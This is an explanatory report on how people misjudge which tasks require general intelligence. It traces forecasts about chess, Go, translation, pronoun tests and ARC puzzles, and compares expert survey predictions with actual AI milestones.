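# Why people misjudge which tasks need intelligence, and how this skews AI risk judgments

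## What it means to say a task needs intelligence

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might turn down a game because it would rather discuss poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion in 1997, could not even answer the question "What is checkmate?"

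Hofstadter's mistake is a common one about AI. People decide that a task requires a mind about as versatile as a person's, and then somebody builds a machine that does the task and little else. The opposite mistake is to think a hard task is simple, usually because people do it without effort, as they do seeing and walking (researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox). When a task is dangerous, the first mistake makes people feel safe until a narrow program does it, and they may then think the program is far more capable than it is. People who make the second mistake expect machines to manage the task soon, and may dismiss a machine that fails at it even if the machine is formidable elsewhere.

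In this report, general intelligence means the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, as most people can. A narrow system performs well on one task or a small family of tasks. Other writers define general intelligence differently. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as having the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten equally weighted broad mental abilities, so excelling at one contributes at most a tenth of the total score.

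All such definitions compare machines with people, and the comparison is imprecise. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ widely and that nobody has fixed the list of tasks on which to compare them with a machine. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) denies that human thinking is general in any meaningful way. Generality also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose top two levels are mastery of most human cognitive domains and mastery of all of them. These problems make it hard to say when general intelligence has arrived. They matter less for judging what a win at chess shows, because a machine that can only play chess doesn't meet any of these definitions.

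### Enough for the task, or necessary for it

"Chess needs intelligence" can mean that general intelligence is enough for chess, so a system that has it will come to play well, given time to learn and practise. It can also mean that general intelligence is necessary, so any system that plays well must have it. Only the second, stronger claim justifies Hofstadter's forecast.

Human performance supports the claim that general intelligence is enough, since people have it and can play chess. This support is limited, because few people ever reach master strength, and for a task like driving they also use eyes and hands that evolution has tuned for millions of years. Still, if ordinary people can learn a task, a machine with abilities as broad as theirs could probably learn it too.

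Human performance is almost no evidence about whether a task could be done without general intelligence. Everyone who has ever played chess or multiplied two large numbers had general intelligence, and nobody can remove it from a person to see whether the skill survives. Engineers answered this question for multiplication by building machines that do it. A child draws on language, memory and attention over years of schooling to learn to multiply reliably, while a pocket calculator has none of these and follows a fixed procedure.

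By the 1980s, programs could also do parts of professional work. *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (Mallery 1988) describes the "expert systems" of the time, which had 300 to 15,000 rules that engineers had drawn from human specialists. These programs could mimic an expert within a tightly bounded subject, but they did not reproduce the expert's reasoning, and they failed when a case fell outside what their programmers had foreseen.

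People are tempted to infer more partly because of their experience with other people. Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a stranger's skill at chess is some reason to expect skill at other mental tasks. But that correlation holds among humans, who have the same kind of brain and much of their upbringing in common, and a chess program has neither that brain nor that upbringing.

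### AI-complete tasks

Researchers call a task AI-complete if they believe only a machine with general intelligence could solve it. Mallery credits the term to Fanya Montalvo and says it describes a problem as hard as the central problem of the field, "making computers as intelligent as people". He applied it to understanding ordinary written language.

Montalvo formed the term "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from the mathematical theory of how hard problems are for computers. NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if fast mechanical procedures, called reductions, can convert every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them. Mathematicians prove that these reductions work, and in 1972 Richard Karp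 used them to prove 21 problems NP-complete.

Nobody has proved anything comparable for translation or vision. Such a proof seems impossible for chess, because no procedure turns a request for a medical diagnosis into a chess position. Yampolskiy excludes chess for this reason in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, since a standard board can hold only a limited amount of information.

Yampolskiy tried to supply the missing mathematics. He defines a problem as AI-complete if people can solve it and if a fast procedure can convert every other problem that people can solve into it. He represents people by a Human Oracle, an imaginary function that can do whatever any human mind can do. His first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a judge puts written questions to a machine and tries to tell it from a person. His proof is that the judge can ask anything, so the test already contains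 every other problem that people can solve. He then extends the result to answering questions, and to understanding speech by running written questions through text-to-speech software. The extension to speech works only if "understanding" a spoken question includes being able to answer it, which requires much more than transcribing it. He also lists machine translation and vision as strong candidates, but doesn't prove that they are AI-complete.

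These arguments also concern complete solutions. Yampolskiy rates programming as at least as hard as any AI-complete problem, because one could ask for a program that replies to a Turing-test judge as an average person would. A system might write nearly every program that anyone wants and still be unable to write that one. Mallery likewise expected a series of increasingly sophisticated language systems to come before the full solution. So the label is easiest to defend for a task with no limits. The tests that people watch for are nearly always limited, such as winning a match or translating a set of documents, and a proof about the unlimited task does not apply to them.

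In practice, calling a problem AI-complete is a matter of opinion. Chow (2007), in *AI-completeness*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, called the term "imprecise but suggestive" and used it in a different sense, for a problem where the methods that produce a solver would also produce a solver for any other problem requiring intelligence. Tic-tac-toe fails this test because the methods that settle it give no clue to how a machine might do original mathematics. Chow suggested, for the sake of argument, that first-rate original mathematics would pass. James Hirschorn (2007), replying under the same title, thought it demonstrably would not, at least if the standard was publication in a high-ranking journal. Neither offered a proof. A 2003 definition by Ahn and colleagues, quoted by Yampolskiy, explicitly depends on opinion, since it counts a problem as hard for AI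 if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that a solution is hard to find.

### How much a success should count

A milestone task is one that people take as a sign of general intelligence or danger when a machine completes it. Unless someone has proved that no less capable machine could do the task, completing it is only evidence, which may be strong or weak.

Philosophers have discussed this problem in connection with the Turing test. Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and such a machine could do well on the test without being intelligent. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* discusses James Moor's reading, in which a good performance is evidence of intelligence that later, poorer performances can outweigh. On that reading, Block's machine is not a problem for the test. Shieber's *The Turing Test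 as Interactive Proof* starts from two attitudes that seem to conflict. Philosophers mostly hold that passing the test does not guarantee intelligence, yet it would seem merely stubborn to deny intelligence to a machine that really passed. Both can be right, because Block's machine is logically possible but could not be built. A table covering every conversation of a hundred words, with ten possible words at each step, would need 10^100 entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A narrow chess machine, by contrast, turned out to be quite practical to build.

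Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on this. Let G mean that a system has general intelligence, N that it is narrow, and S that it succeeds at the task. P(G | S) is the probability that the system is general, given that it succeeded:

P(G | S) = P(S | G) × P(G) / (P(S | G) × P(G) + P(S | N) × P(N))

Suppose that before a test there is a 5% chance that the system is general, and that a general system would succeed 90% of the time and a narrow one 1% of the time. The probability that the system is general and succeeds is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the probability that it is narrow and succeeds is 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095. Success therefore raises the chance that the system is general to 0.045 / 0.0545, or about 83%. If a narrow system would instead succeed half the time, the second probability becomes 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475, and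 success raises the chance only to 0.045 / 0.52, or about 9%. Two people who disagree only about how often a narrow system would succeed could therefore see the same success, and one would become fairly sure that the system is general while the other would barely change their estimate.

The diagnostic value of a task is how much success or failure on it should change one's estimate of a system's wider ability. For a success, it depends on the ratio of P(S | G), the probability that a general system succeeds, to P(S | N), the probability that a narrow system does. If general systems succeed 90% of the time, the ratio is 90 when narrow systems succeed 1% of the time and 1.8 when they succeed half the time.

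When people misread a milestone, they usually misjudge that third number, the narrow system's chance of success. The general system's chance is easier to estimate because people are general systems, and anyone can watch them do the task. An estimate for narrow systems has to account for programs that nobody has written yet. Forecasters can't imagine how such a program might work, so they put its chance close to zero.

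It also matters which narrow systems the figure describes. Payroll software has no chance at chess, but the program in a chess match is one that a team has built for chess, perhaps over many years, and a famous milestone attracts such teams. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports François Chollet's closely related complaint that AI benchmark scores measure skill, which enough training data can produce without any general capacity to reason. The figure should be settled before the test. If someone raises it only afterwards, critics may attribute this to the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

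Passing many different tests can provide much of the evidence that passing a single test lacks. Suppose one system takes ten different tests, and that on each of them a general system would succeed 90% of the time and a narrow one 50% of the time. If the results are independent, the likelihood ratio for passing all ten is 1.8 to the tenth power, about 357, which raises the estimated probability that the system is general from 5% to about 95%. But the results may not be independent. If the same training data happened to cover all ten tests, passing all of them might be little more evidence than passing one.

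Failure is also evidence about whether a system is general, but people overestimate how much it shows when they mistake a hard task for a simple one. In the example of a single test that a narrow system passes half the time, a failure lowers the estimated chance that the system is general from 5% to about 1%, a larger proportional change than success would have brought. But this assumes that a general system would fail only one time in ten, and people are most confident of that when they find the task effortless themselves. If a general system would also fail half the time, the failure leaves the estimate at 5%. Hendrycks and colleagues judged in 2025 that the AI systems of the day were narrower overall than well-educated people but far smarter on some specific tasks. When such a system fails at something any child can do, the failure is a poor guide to what else it can do.

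## Chess, Go, translation and pronouns: tasks said to need general intelligence

### Chess

Chess is the oldest well-documented case in which experts underestimated the chance that a narrow machine would succeed. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, AI pioneers who had written a chess program themselves, argued that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Because no player can calculate a game of chess to the end, they thought a strong player must judge which moves are worth examining. They recognized that someone might instead find a trick that was to chess what the wheel is to the leg, and that the resulting machine could play superbly while revealing nothing about human thought, but they saw no sign of such a trick.

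In 1957, Simon forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks some of the period's optimism may have come from treating chess as roughly equivalent to the whole problem of AI. He quotes a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who observed in hindsight that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

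The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the field's best-known critic, also thought that chess drew on distinctively human abilities, and he concluded that programs would get stuck. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he divided intelligent activities into four types and argued that programmers could capture only two. The others depended on abilities he thought digital computers lacked, such as using cues at the edge of one's attention and telling the essential from the accidental. He argued that a chess player zeroes in on a promising part of the board before counting out any moves. He cited the failure to produce a chess champion as evidence, but conceded that only experience would show how far programs could get without the missing abilities.

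The AI researcher Seymour Papert replied, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, that Dreyfus kept treating his inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe none would work. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), beat Dreyfus at chess. Dreyfus's pessimism about timing was more accurate. *AI prediction case study 2* credits him with foreseeing, as an outsider, that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that even decent chess computers were a long way off.

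Hofstadter gave a different reason for his 1979 forecast. He thought real intelligence depends on being able to step back and survey what one is doing, or to "jump out of the system", and that a program with that ability would not stay confined to chess. He presented this as a personal opinion that might change. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, reasoned similarly in 1989 after winning two games against a predecessor of Deep Blue. He said a computer that could beat the champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, which he considered impossible.

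IBM built Deep Blue to beat Kasparov, which it did in a six-game match in May 1997. To choose a move, the program searched ahead from the current position, generating its own possible moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on to a certain depth. A formula scored the resulting positions by adding up features such as the pieces on the board and the safety of the king. The program then worked backwards from the scores, on the assumption that Kasparov would always pick the reply worst for the machine. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* traces the scoring system to Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who advised IBM.

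Suppose Deep Blue can play move A or move B. Kasparov's replies to A lead to scores of +1 and 0, so A guarantees at least 0. The first reply to B that the program examines leads to −5. The program can drop B without examining the other replies, because Kasparov could choose this one and leave Deep Blue worse off than if it had played A.

This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means examining 35^8 positions, or about 2.25 trillion. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue's top speed, that would take more than three hours. If the program looks at the best moves first, pruning cuts the number to roughly 2 × 35^4, or 3 million, which takes a small fraction of a second. Newell and Simon had seen no wheel for chess, but Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* lists them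 among several independent inventors of alpha-beta pruning, which is part of one.

This design gave the machine no other skill. Yet in the first game of the 1997 match, it made a sacrifice so odd that Kasparov thought it showed either human interference or something like human creativity. According to Distillations, Murray Campbell, one of the engineers, revealed long afterwards that a glitch had made the program pick a move at random.

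Some people had expected search to succeed at chess. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other and found that each extra move of search depth added roughly 200 points to its rating, which suggested that faster hardware would keep making programs stronger. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from chess programs' progress and expected one to beat the best human players by 2000. Davis recalls finding Hofstadter's forecast far-fetched even in 1979, though he acknowledges that hindsight may be affecting his memory.

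By February 1996, just after Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, two of the forecasters had changed their minds. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story, quotes both. Simon said he had not understood that computers would match people through brute force rather than selectivity. Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't, just as flying doesn't require flapping wings. The philosopher John Searle, who denied that machines could think at all, told the same reporter that chess was mathematically trivial, because the players have perfect information and every position has a best move.

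### Go

After the 1997 match, newspapers turned to Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones. That July, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that a computer might not beat people at Go for a hundred years or more. The reporter, George Johnson, wrote that a win over a human champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing.

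There was good reason to think that Deep Blue's method would fail at Go. A Go position offers around 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 3.9 billion positions, compared with 1.5 million in chess. Go positions are also much harder to score. A chess program can judge a position fairly well by counting pieces, but all Go stones are alike, and whether a group of them survives may depend on play many moves later.

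AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. It still searched through possible moves, but neural networks supplied the judgment that nobody had managed to write down as a formula. DeepMind trained one network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games, until it could predict the player's next move more than half the time. DeepMind then had an improved version of this network play many games against itself, and trained another network on those games to estimate from a position who would win. The search used the first network's predictions to decide which moves to explore, and combined the second network's estimates with the results of fast simulated games. The move-predicting network narrowed the choice to a few promising moves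 before any calculation began, which is roughly what Dreyfus had thought programmers could not capture.

AlphaGo could only play Go. Its successor AlphaZero (2017) learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the method relied on rules that a computer can simulate perfectly. The pessimists were right that Go needed more than brute force, but they were wrong to think it needed a humanlike mind. The date they predicted was about 80 years too late. Even Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest earlier Go programs, guessed in 2014 that it would take another ten years, though he added that he did not like making predictions.

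### Translation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) made a more specific case against machine translation by naming a piece of knowledge that a machine would need. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, he imagined a story in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator has to choose between them because many languages have different words for the two. Any competent reader chooses the playpen, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could.

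Many researchers believed that a machine could settle such cases by taking in enough of the surrounding words, as the mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed in an influential 1949 memorandum. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for intelligent readers. The story never mentions sizes, but readers choose the playpen because they know that a toy box is larger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Neighbouring words can even mislead. A rule that picks the writing instrument whenever "inkstand" is nearby gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

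His colleagues usually replied that someone should give the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this hopeless, because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and there is no limit to the number of facts people know. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, without storing any of these facts separately. He granted that a machine might be able to make such inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

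Bar-Hillel limited his conclusion to the foreseeable future, and to translation as good as a qualified human's with no human help. He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. His practical aim was to persuade researchers to build machines that worked with a human editor, which he thought feasible. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation would "never approach" that of qualified translators, even for scientific texts. Oettinger (1963), who also worked on machine translation, broadly agreed with the critique.

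Bar-Hillel's *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) had a section warning against overestimating statistics, and statistical methods are what eventually produced useful translations. Around 1990, researchers at IBM built a system that learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, it looked for the English sentence e that maximised

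P(e) × P(f | e)

Here P(e) is the probability of the English text e, and P(f | e) is the probability that e would be translated into the French text f. The system estimated both from the texts. It contained no facts about the size of playpens, and could choose the right "pen" only if word patterns happened to make it more probable. That is a serious weakness on sentences about boxes in pens, but most sentences don't depend on such facts. Google launched a statistical translation service in 2006 and began moving it to neural networks in 2016, by which time it had hundreds of millions of users. Most managed without an editor, because they wanted a usable translation more than a perfect one. Both versions were narrow systems that could only translate.

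Large language models learn to predict the next word across a vast collection of text, and in the process pick up much of the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. Current models translate his sentence correctly and can explain why the box is not in a writing pen. They also answer questions and write software, so they are far more general than any earlier translation program. Bar-Hillel was largely right that the hardest sentences need broad knowledge of the world, but wrong that no machine could acquire it.

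### Pronouns

The computer scientist Hector Levesque built a test from the same kind of sentence and proposed it as a replacement for the Turing test. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained an early example. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the test's history, and its co-author Ernest Davis wrote most of the test sentences.

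Levesque's standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." A program has to identify what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it the suitcase. Because one word reverses the answer, a crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets only one of the two versions right. Guessing scores 50%, while people should score close to 100%. The designers also excluded pairs that a program could solve from words that often occur together. They rejected a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because it is going "so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" tend to appear in the same texts.

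Levesque's strongest claim was that anything able to answer a series of these questions would very probably be thinking in the full sense that applies to people. He then retreated to a more modest claim, that people would call its behaviour thinking if they saw it in a person.

For several years the test looked very hard. At a contest in 2016 no program did much better than chance, and *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original sentences, 57.1%, to 2018. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% with BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained it further on similar sentences, then blanked out the pronoun and compared the probabilities it gave the two candidates. In November 2019 another group reached 90.1% with a related model, RoBERTa, after further training on tens of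 thousands of pronoun problems.

These systems were partly general. Engineers could adapt the same model to many language tasks, but each task needed its own additional training, and the adapted models could not hold a conversation or plan. Kocijan and colleagues accept that solving Winograd schemas does not amount to commonsense reasoning, let alone intelligence.

Several people had warned the test's designers. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, said in 2011 that a smart graduate student could probably work out how to solve the test, and Kocijan later did much of this. Craig Boutilier asked them in 2012 whether success on the test would by itself convince them that a system was intelligent. The most detailed warning came from Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess. He wrote to Davis in February 2011 that clever engineers would find tricks for this one kind of sentence "without solving the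 problem of understanding whatsoever". He was right, although the test seemed much closer to ordinary thought than chess did.

### Abstract puzzles

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet presented the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test meant to resist such shortcuts. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and a rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, for instance by completing a symmetrical shape or picking out the object that appears most often. Developers have not seen the puzzles in the test set, and the puzzles draw on basic ideas such as objects and counting, so long practice should help little. Three people with high IQs, working separately, solved every puzzle between them.

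Chollet argued that a machine with human-level scores on ARC could learn many kinds of tasks from a few demonstrations, including ones that normally require humanlike fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems). He based this on the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests, which may not hold for machines. He called his own claims "highly speculative" and wrote that they might fail, as Newell's hopes for chess had, especially if ARC could be solved by shortcuts that don't require intelligence. *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) added that a machine might reason well enough to solve ARC but still lack the other abilities that human problem-solving requires.

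In 2019 he also thought that no existing technique, including deep learning, could make much progress on the puzzles, and he suggested a system that searches for short programs fitting the examples. In June 2024 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year. That October, *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) again argued that deep learning was not enough. A prize competition in 2024 raised the best score on its private puzzles from 33% to 55.5%, partly through program search of the kind he favoured. In December 2024 o3, an OpenAI language model that works through long chains of reasoning before answering, scored 87.5% on another hidden set using a very large amount of computing power, and 75.7% using less.

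Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Results* gives these scores for a selection of models:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
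| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | November 10 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (DeepSeek) | October 17 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so fast that a low score soon became a poor guide to what models could do. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The blogger ddxgz cited these scores in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* as evidence of how far models were behind people. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

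That figure depends on the test conditions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. The choice of software affects whether the solver counts as narrow, because software written specially for the games could itself solve much of the task. Chollet's rule, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, allows developers to use general settings available to all customers but not software made for the benchmark.

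With OpenAI's software, Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines learned to finish the games. It does not consider the result proof of general intelligence, and it had said before any model came close that a perfect score would not prove it. Unlike much of life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

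Astra is nonetheless a general-purpose model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports leading results in software engineering, science and professional work, and a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. When ARC Prize gave Astra somewhere to run code, the model wrote its own search programs and models of each game, so a deep learning system was using the method Chollet prefers.

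### Narrow solvers and general ones

Only some of these predictions failed. Those about chess and Go did, because Deep Blue and AlphaGo won without any wider ability. Levesque's strong claim about pronouns also failed, although the winning systems had learned a good deal about language in general. Whether the prediction about translation failed depends on how good the translation has to be. Narrow programs were good enough for most everyday uses, and the broad knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought necessary came with language models. Chollet expected a human-level ARC solver to be useful well beyond the puzzles, and the models that now lead on ARC do have such wider uses.

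Even so, the fact that a general system solved a task doesn't show that the task needed one. In 1997 no general system existed, so the program that beat Kasparov had to be narrow. By 2026 developers had general models and routinely tried them on each new test, so a general model would often be the first to solve it, whether or not a narrower program could have. Nobody knows how well specialised programs would have done on ARC if researchers had spent another decade on them.

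Five famous cases also don't establish how often such forecasts fail, because people tend to remember the ones that went most wrong, and sometimes remember them as bolder than they were. Muehlhauser cites Simon's much-quoted 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. But in the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involved rough physical surroundings or dealing with others face to face.

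Anyone who took Hofstadter's forecast literally in 1997 would have concluded that Deep Blue had general intelligence, and might have been alarmed by a machine that could only play chess. But someone who learned from Deep Blue to dismiss every milestone as a trick would also have dismissed Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. When OpenAI announced that result, it also reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability.

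## Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks, from 2016 to 2026

Measuring how often experts misjudge tasks requires a list of tasks set in advance and many researchers' forecasts of when AI will be able to do each one. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has collected such forecasts four times since 2016.

### How AI Impacts asked

The respondents had all recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 352 people took part in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest survey, from December 2024. They estimated when machines would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or proving theorems, and when human-level AI would arrive.

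AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year, even if no lab would choose to. It defined human-level AI in two ways and gave each definition to a different group. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions require more than general intelligence, because a machine as versatile as an ordinary person would still be worse at surgery than the best surgeon.

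Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe how they turned the 2023 survey answers into dates. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. If one researcher sees an 80% chance that AI will be able to do a task by 2040 and another sees a 20% chance, the average for 2040 is 50%, so 2040 becomes the headline date even though it is neither researcher's own 50% date.

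Each respondent in 2023 gave dates for only four of the 39 tasks, so about 250 people answered for each task, and mostly different people answered for different tasks. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a 15% response rate and a $50 reward for taking part. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average researcher contacted. Grace and colleagues also warn that the respondents are experts in AI research, which is a different skill from forecasting.

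### Forecast dates and actual dates

The table compares some of the researchers' forecasts from 2016 and 2023 with what happened. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the 2016 forecasts. Each forecast is the year by which the researchers collectively gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do the task.

| Task | Forecast (survey) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds | 2019 (2016) | Missed: not done by 2023 |
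| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 (2016) | 2019: the program Pluribus beat professionals in six-player games |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker | 2022 (2016) | Missed: robots could fold laundry in 2024, but more slowly than people |
| Build any LEGO set from its instructions with general-purpose robot hands | 2025 (2016) | Missed |
| Write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade | 2026 (2016) | 2023: GPT-4 |
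| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 (2023) | Not yet |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 (2016) | 2025: DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2060 (2016), 2045 (2023) | 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 (2023) | September 2026 |
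| High-level machine intelligence | 2061 (2016), 2047 (2023) | Not yet |

Some of these outcomes are judgement calls. For example, nobody entered Pluribus in the World Series of Poker, and the theorem question was about a machine that routinely proves theorems on its own and also comes up with the theorems to prove.

As of 2023, the 2016 forecasts looked rather good. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counted six milestones that the researchers had dated too early and six that they had dated too late, which is about what one should expect when each date marks a 50% chance. Only the Angry Birds milestone fell outside the period in which the researchers had been 90% sure it would happen.

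Such counts, and the table, are biased toward showing tasks done earlier than forecast, because in 2026 a task forecast for 2050 can already have been done early but can't yet be late. Many of the distant forecasts that look fine today may prove far too optimistic. A fair count of errors in both directions will be possible only after the forecast dates have passed.

Some respondents also seem to have lost track of what machines could already do. AI Impacts kept the 2016 tasks on its list even if people thought a machine had since done them, and respondents in 2022 gave future dates for several that machines had arguably already done.

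### The order of the dates

The order of the forecast dates suggests which tasks researchers thought needed general intelligence, though AI Impacts did not ask them directly. High-level machine intelligence requires machines to beat people at everything, so it arrives only when they can do the hardest task better than people. A researcher who thought a narrow program could prove good theorems would probably expect such a program well before then, while one who thought theorem-proving required the whole range of human abilities would give the two milestones similar dates.

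Researchers' forecasts for mathematics were very similar to their forecasts for human-level AI. In 2016 they expected AI to prove publishable theorems by about 2060 and to reach high-level machine intelligence by 2061. By 2023 those dates had moved to 2045 for theorems and 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. Both forecasts moved together, as they would if researchers thought of the two achievements as more or less the same event.

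The forecast for solving a Millennium Prize problem was later still, at 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important open questions in mathematics, and people had solved only one of them before AI did. Researchers could reasonably expect AI to solve such a problem only after it reached human level. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, since 1859, so a machine could be better than all of them and still need a few more years. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that by December 2024 the median date for a problem of this rank was about 2054.

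The hint gets much weaker if human-level AI is defined as full automation of labor. In 2023 the researchers put that at 2116, about 70 years after publishable theorems, so by this definition they expected research mathematics to be an early success. Grace and colleagues find the gap between the dates for the two definitions surprising, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. They don't know what explains it. Respondents may have pictured more physical work when they thought about occupations, or thinking about particular jobs first may have made them more cautious.

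Another group of experts expected the mathematics sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers its first three rounds, with 339 experts. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%.

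The panellists also wrote down their reasons, whereas AI Impacts' dates come without any. Those who thought a solution likely often pointed to AI's gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and to the fact that a machine can check a proof. Those who doubted it tended to reply that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. They were judging what the task requires by how hard it is for people.

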